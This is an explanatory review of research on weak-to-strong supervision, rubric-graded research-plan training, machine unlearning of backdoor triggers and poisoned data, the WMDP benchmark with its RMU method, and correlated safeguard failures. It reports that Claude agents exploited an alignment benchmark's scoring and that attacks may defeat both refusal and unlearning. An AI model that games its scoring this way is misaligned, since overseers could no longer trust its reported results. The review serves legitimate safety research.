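To identify which labels to trust, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activations whether its answer was correct. They kept only the labels with the highest scores. On general-knowledge questions, the supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters that was right 52.6% of the time, and the student had 14 billion parameters. Training on the filtered labels raised the student's accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1%, about the same as training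 on true labels (87.0%). Over eight such pairings, the filtered labels did significantly better than true labels once and were statistically indistinguishable from them five times.

This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that students reach the union ceiling. Randomly chosen labels from the same supervisor raised the student to 86.0% even though they were often wrong, which points to elicitation. On chess puzzles, the largest student scored 44.1% with filtered labels and 39.9% with true labels. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student still scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The filter also needs true labels from a similar task, and it worked less well when the task format changed.

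Better training methods may close much of the old gap too. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap for a small pair of Qwen models. Claude agents recovered 97% after five more days. Anthropic also found that the agents exploited the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results vanished in production. The 97% is good evidence about one benchmark, but it is much weaker evidence about weak supervision in general.

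### Why disagreement might help

Theorists have found other reasons to expect a link between disagreement and gain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises an earlier result, due to Moses Charikar and colleagues, as

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε),

where misfit is how far the trained student's predictions remain from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder. In the simplest case, the student can represent the true answers but not all of the supervisor's mistakes. Whatever it fails to imitate is then pure error, and it improves by exactly that amount. Misfit is known only after training, whereas Goel and colleagues measured similarity beforehand. The 2025 paper objects that such analyses often assume the student can represent the truth, without explaining why a larger student is usually needed.

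Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, consider models that both have enough capacity for the task. The supervisor still makes mistakes because it learned from a limited number n of noisy labels. Suppose the supervisor relies on d_w independent features and the student on d_s, with an overlap of d_o, and the supervisor labels N examples for the student. The part of the student's error that comes from the noise is then proportional to

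d_o/n + (d_s/N) · (d_w − d_o)/n.

The supervisor's error is proportional to d_w/n. The student inherits all the noise in the features they share, but the noise in the supervisor's other features is effectively random for the student and largely averages out. With d_w = 50, d_s = 20 and N = 1,000, the supervisor's error is 50/n, while the student's is 20.6/n if the overlap is 20 and 5.9/n if it is 5. They illustrate this with one model that recognises a car's brand by its logo and another that uses the shape of the body. Mistakes about body shapes will mostly be unrelated to the logos, so a student that uses logos can ignore them.

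In this account, a dissimilar supervisor helps because its mistakes are easier to filter out, and the student doesn't need to gain new knowledge. Dong and colleagues cite the correlation found by Goel and colleagues as support. That correlation fits Dong and colleagues' theory at least as well as it fits the complementary knowledge explanation, so it can't decide between the two alone. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) also derives that less similar supervisors produce larger gains, in a model where the training data contain misleading cues.

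Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, come closer to Goel's explanation. In one of their models, the student learns easy, task-specific features from the supervisor and gets the hard ones from its own pretraining. They also show that a student can beat its supervisor just because its training limits overfitting better, without either model having special knowledge.

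These theories suggest that the overall amount of disagreement is too crude a measure for choosing a supervisor. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the student's performance depends on which of the supervisor's errors it inherits. They compare two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better when the supervisors' largest errors are of a kind it cannot represent and therefore cannot learn.

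Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data isn't enough to determine how best to weight the supervisors. They construct two cases in which the supervisors' outputs and the trained students are identical but the true answers differ, and the best weighting in one case is the reverse of the best weighting in the other. A developer therefore needs some true labels, though possibly not many. Their proofs cover linear learners and their experiments use synthetic data, so it is still unclear how often accuracy is misleading in practice.

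### A grader with inside information

Goel later worked on a case where the grader and the student start out as the same model. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn higher rewards, with a frozen copy of the original model as the grader. The grader should share nearly all of the student's blind spots, at least at first.

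They gave the grader an advantage by showing it information that the student couldn't see. Another model had read published papers and extracted from each a research goal, a reference solution and a rubric of ten requirements for a good plan. The student saw only the goal. The grader could check whether a plan included, say, a necessary comparison, without having to come up with that comparison. A requirement counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as avoiding vagueness. The reward was the share of requirements satisfied, with a penalty for plans over 750 words or in the wrong format.

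Machine learning experts compared plans for 100 research goals and preferred the trained model's in 70% of their judgments. The goal-specific rubrics seem to have mattered a great deal. In tests on a smaller student, training raised the share of satisfied items from 12% to 29.7%, but only to 20.9% without those rubrics, according to Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model used as an outside grader.

The rubrics did not remove every shared weakness. After about 120 training steps, the frozen copy's grades kept rising, but Claude 4 Sonnet's began to diverge from them. The copy also rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude rated them as less and less so. The experts agreed with Claude, preferring the trained model's plans for feasibility only 36% of the time. The guidelines asked for economy, but the grader had to judge it largely on its own. Goel and colleagues used Claude's grades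 to choose a version from step 100, before the divergence. They note that developers of the most capable models would have no stronger model to use for this and would need human experts.

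## Unlearning benchmarks: removing bad data and dangerous knowledge

Before he studied how models teach one another, Goel worked on machine unlearning, the removal of chosen data or knowledge from a trained model. Its original purpose was privacy. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed it in 2015, and it became more important with laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a "right to be forgotten". Deleting someone's record from a database may not be enough if a model has memorised it.

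The ideal solution is to delete the record from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. This takes a great deal of computation for large models, so researchers look for procedures that need less and produce nearly the same model as retraining would.

### When the developer finds only some of the bad data

In the privacy case, the people who ask for deletion say which records to remove. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2024) covers the case where a developer learns after training that someone manipulated part of the data. (Goel, who was funded through the MATS programme, was joint first author with Ameya Prabhu.) Nobody can check every item in a dataset collected from the web, but the developer can carefully inspect a random sample and so find a random subset of the manipulated items. The fraction of manipulated items found is α.

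If α is 1, retraining without the bad samples solves the problem. If α is lower, the remaining data still contain manipulated samples, so retraining teaches the model the same harmful behaviour again and is no longer the ideal. In privacy-oriented unlearning, the ideal result is known, and the difficulty is reaching it with less computation. Corrective unlearning is also a statistical problem, because the developer must work out from a few bad samples what the others did to the model.

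Goel and colleagues point out that, according to learning theory, a detector trained on the known bad samples may be unable to find the rest when the known samples are few, the data have many dimensions and the manipulation is hard to spot. In one of their experiments, the developer has at most 500 known samples, each an image described by 3,072 numbers.

They score a method on corrected accuracy, the share of right answers on new inputs of the kind that the manipulation affects, and retain accuracy, the share of right answers on all other inputs. The target for both is the score of a model retrained without the manipulated samples. Privacy-oriented unlearning usually lowers accuracy because it removes good data. Corrective unlearning should raise accuracy on the affected inputs because the data it removes are wrong.

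### A hidden trigger and swapped labels

The benchmark uses image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and on PCam, a set of lymph node scans labelled by whether they contain cancer. In the first manipulation, a backdoor, the attacker turns 0.3% of an image's pixels white in the bottom right corner, about three pixels in a CIFAR image, and relabels the image as class zero. A model trained on such images behaves normally unless an image contains the white patch. In the second manipulation, the attacker changes only labels, swapping them for half of the images in each of two classes, such as cats and dogs. This can also happen by accident if annotators misunderstand their instructions.

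Goel and colleagues tested five methods at ten values of α, from 10% to 100%. The table gives the results on the two CIFAR datasets.

| Method | What it does | Hidden trigger | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains a new model without the samples found | No gain below 80% found | Improves steadily as α rises |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on the remaining data | Poor until most are found | Better than Scrub, but needs a large α |
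| Scrub | Moves away from the old model's outputs on the samples found and stays close to them elsewhere | Better than fine-tuning, but still poor | Worse than fine-tuning |
| Bad Teacher | Imitates an untrained network on the samples found and the old model elsewhere | Poor | Poor |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | Shrinks the weights most tied to the samples found | Works from 10% found | No gain |

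Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 carry the trigger, and the developer finds 350 of them and retrains on everything else. The other 150 still train the model to associate a white patch with class zero, and the retrained model does no better on images with the patch than the original. Even finding 400 is not enough to remove the backdoor. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when they poisoned only 100 images, so even a small number of missed images can do damage.

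Retraining works better with swapped labels, and Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) offer a good explanation in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*. They rank corruptions by regularity, or how much the bad samples have in common. A trigger is highly regular, so a model can learn the rule from a few examples and apply it to every image with the patch. Random labelling errors have no common pattern, and those left in the data do little harm beyond the mislabelled images themselves. Swapped labels fall between these extremes.

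Selective Synaptic Dampening, or SSD, was the only method that removed the trigger from the CIFAR models when the developer had found few of the bad samples. Jack Foster and colleagues had devised it for ordinary unlearning. For each weight in the network, SSD estimates how sensitive the model's error on the bad samples is to that weight, and divides this by the same quantity for the remaining data. It then shrinks every weight whose ratio exceeds a threshold, with higher ratios leading to more shrinkage. SSD took about 2 minutes on average, compared with 50 minutes for retraining.

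Given just 50 of the 500 poisoned images, SSD restored accuracy on images with the trigger. But it lowered accuracy on other images by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and from 90.5% to about 81.6% on CIFAR-10. Few developers would accept the CIFAR-10 result, which means almost twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. SSD was also very sensitive to its settings, and on swapped labels it did no better than leaving the model alone.

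Goel and colleagues suspected that the trigger's effect is concentrated in a few outlier weights, while the confusion between two classes is spread across many. They compared the ratios that SSD calculates in each case and found that a few weights had ratios of around 800 with the trigger, while no ratio reached 200 with swapped labels. This fits their explanation well, and it makes sense that a network could store a rule about a white patch separately from everything else it has learned. It doesn't explain the loss on ordinary images, which probably happened because SSD also shrank weights that those images need.

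They tested only the trigger on the medical scans, and the results were almost the same. The exception was Scrub, which now worked even when α was low. With only two classes, pushing the model away from the wrong label is the same as pushing it towards the right one.

### Whether newer methods do better

Stefan Schoepf and Jack Foster, who had both worked on SSD, reduced its side effects on this benchmark within months. Their method, *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024), alters more and more weights until the model's accuracy on the known poisoned samples falls below a set level. It cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But Potion still relies on the corruption being concentrated in a few weights, and Schoepf and colleagues found that it fails badly on less regular corruption.

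Schoepf and colleagues designed their own method, REM, to work when the remaining data are contaminated. Training on those data teaches the network the corruption again, but a method that avoids them cannot repair the accuracy it has lost. REM therefore adds new, randomly initialised neurons to the network. It first removes what corruption it can from the original part, using only the known bad samples. It then trains on the remaining data in a way that steers the leftover corruption into the new neurons, and finally switches those neurons off. In tests on triggers, swapped labels and random labelling errors, with between 10% and 100% of the bad samples found, REM was the only method that did well throughout.

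*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when the developer has found less than 80% of the bad data. That is true of most methods in the original benchmark, but it is now too broad a claim, and SSD was already an exception for triggers in 2024.

Subtler attacks are a bigger problem. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods, including SSD and Scrub, on an image classifier and on GPT-2. They made the task easier in one respect by giving each method every poisoned sample (α = 1), so retraining would have worked. Each method could use up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. No method removed every kind of poison.

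Success depended heavily on the attack. One attack aimed to make the image classifier worse in general, and poisoning 2.5% of the training data cut its accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the clean images raised accuracy to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. Further training typically failed against an attack that makes the model misclassify particular images. The attacker leaves the labels alone and makes small changes to the training images, so there is no white patch to find. *MUBox* (2025), another comparison in which the developer has identified the poisoned data, also found that success varies with the type and setting of the attack.

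Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a test for leftover traces of the removed data. They added random noise to some training images, kept a record of it, and checked after unlearning whether the model's responses to the original images still correlated with that noise. The correlation remained for every method. Most of the methods had passed a standard privacy test, in which the model's error on an example is used to infer whether that example was in the training data, so a developer relying on that test would have concluded that they worked.

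They think these failures happen because poisoned samples move a model further than ordinary samples do, and in a direction in which training on clean data barely moves it. They support this with experiments on simple linear models, so the explanation is less certain for deep networks. REM might do better than the eight methods because it does more than train on clean data, but Schoepf and colleagues tested it on triggers and wrong labels, not on poisons of this kind.

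This work also hasn't settled what happens when the known samples are unrepresentative. Goel and colleagues assume that the developer finds a random subset of the bad samples and never flags a clean image by mistake. Real detectors probably find the most obvious ones first. An attacker who knew the unlearning method could also design the poison to survive it, and Goel and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

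### WMDP and dangerous knowledge

Unlearning can also target knowledge that is accurate but dangerous. The developer cannot list the training samples responsible, because a model may have learned it by combining information from thousands of harmless documents. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test and an unlearning method for this case. Goel was one of its 57 authors.

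WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Governments and AI companies already had private tests of dangerous capabilities, but outside researchers couldn't use them to develop safeguards. Publishing truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard, so WMDP covers related knowledge instead, and experts removed any questions they considered sensitive. A model that knows the answers probably has more dangerous knowledge too, and a method that removes the knowledge WMDP tests should also remove the more dangerous knowledge.

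Li and colleagues checked this using 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is reassuring, but the check covered only one model and one of the three subjects. WMDP also measures only knowledge. An attack also requires materials and practical skill, so a high score does not show that a model could help much.

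The unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. RMU needs two collections of text. The "forget" texts cover the dangerous subjects and include biology papers and documents about hacking. The "retain" texts are Wikipedia articles. Neither collection includes the WMDP questions, so a lower score can't come from training on the test.

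RMU picks one layer and a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout. Let h(t) be the layer's activations for a word fragment t in the model that RMU is changing, and h₀(t) the activations in a frozen copy of the original. Training then minimises

average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget texts + w · average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain texts,

where c is a large number and w sets the balance between the two goals. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards the same large, meaningless vector, whatever the text is about. The later layers then can't make use of them. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. RMU changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

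Li and colleagues applied RMU to biosecurity and cybersecurity, but not to chemistry, where they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
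| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

On biosecurity, Zephyr-7B's score fell by 32.5 points, about 84% of the 38.7 points it had scored above chance, while its MMLU score fell by 1 point. SSD did much worse on the same model, leaving the biosecurity score at 50.2% and lowering MMLU to 40.7%. Dangerous knowledge evidently isn't stored in a few outlier weights as a white patch is, or at least SSD could not find them.

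RMU did more damage in some subjects than the MMLU average shows. Scores in college biology and college computer science held up, but scores in virology and computer security fell sharply. These subjects are the closest to the dangerous material, and a vaccine researcher or a security engineer would ask about them. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved users access to the original model, which would help such people but requires the developer to verify who they are.

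A low score could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model can't express it. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the activations at every layer, and these did only slightly better than chance. But Li and colleagues conceded that RMU may obscure the knowledge more than it removes it, because it changes only three layers. Later researchers found that they could often recover the knowledge.

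Researchers still use WMDP to test new unlearning methods. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* used its biosecurity and cybersecurity questions to compare a new method with RMU, the method published with WMDP, on Zephyr-7B and the small model Phi-1.5. The new method did better on both measures, with lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU. However, Zephyr-7B dates from 2023, and a low WMDP score is as ambiguous as it was in 2024, so results like this don't show that unlearning would protect a current model.

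### Safeguards that fail together

Li and colleagues proposed unlearning as a complement to refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, and a user who gets past the refusal can get it. Unlearning is meant to prevent this by removing the knowledge. In their 2025 paper on model similarity, however, Goel and his co-authors cite later evidence that unlearning acts much like refusal training, so an attack that defeats one may also defeat the other.

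How much this matters depends on how far the failures overlap. Suppose each safeguard alone fails against a share p of attacks, and the correlation between their failures is ρ. The share of attacks that get past both is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks succeed. That rises to 5.5% if the failures have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if the correlation is 1, so in that last case the second safeguard adds nothing.

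Side effects, by contrast, should overlap. If two safeguards each spoil a model's answers to 5% of harmless questions, the total damage is 5% if they affect the same questions, but 10% if there is no overlap. Goel and his co-authors therefore recommend combining safeguards whose benefits are unrelated and whose side effects overlap. They suggest that measuring how similar models are after different interventions could help identify such combinations, and help funders spread their money across research that won't all fail for the same reason.

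They did not try this on any real pair of safeguards. Similarity on ordinary exam questions might reveal shared side effects but would reveal little about shared weaknesses. Measuring those would require recording which attacks each safeguard stops. Even then, the formula would probably be too optimistic, because it treats attacks as random draws, while a real attacker can keep trying until one gets past both safeguards and then reuse it.
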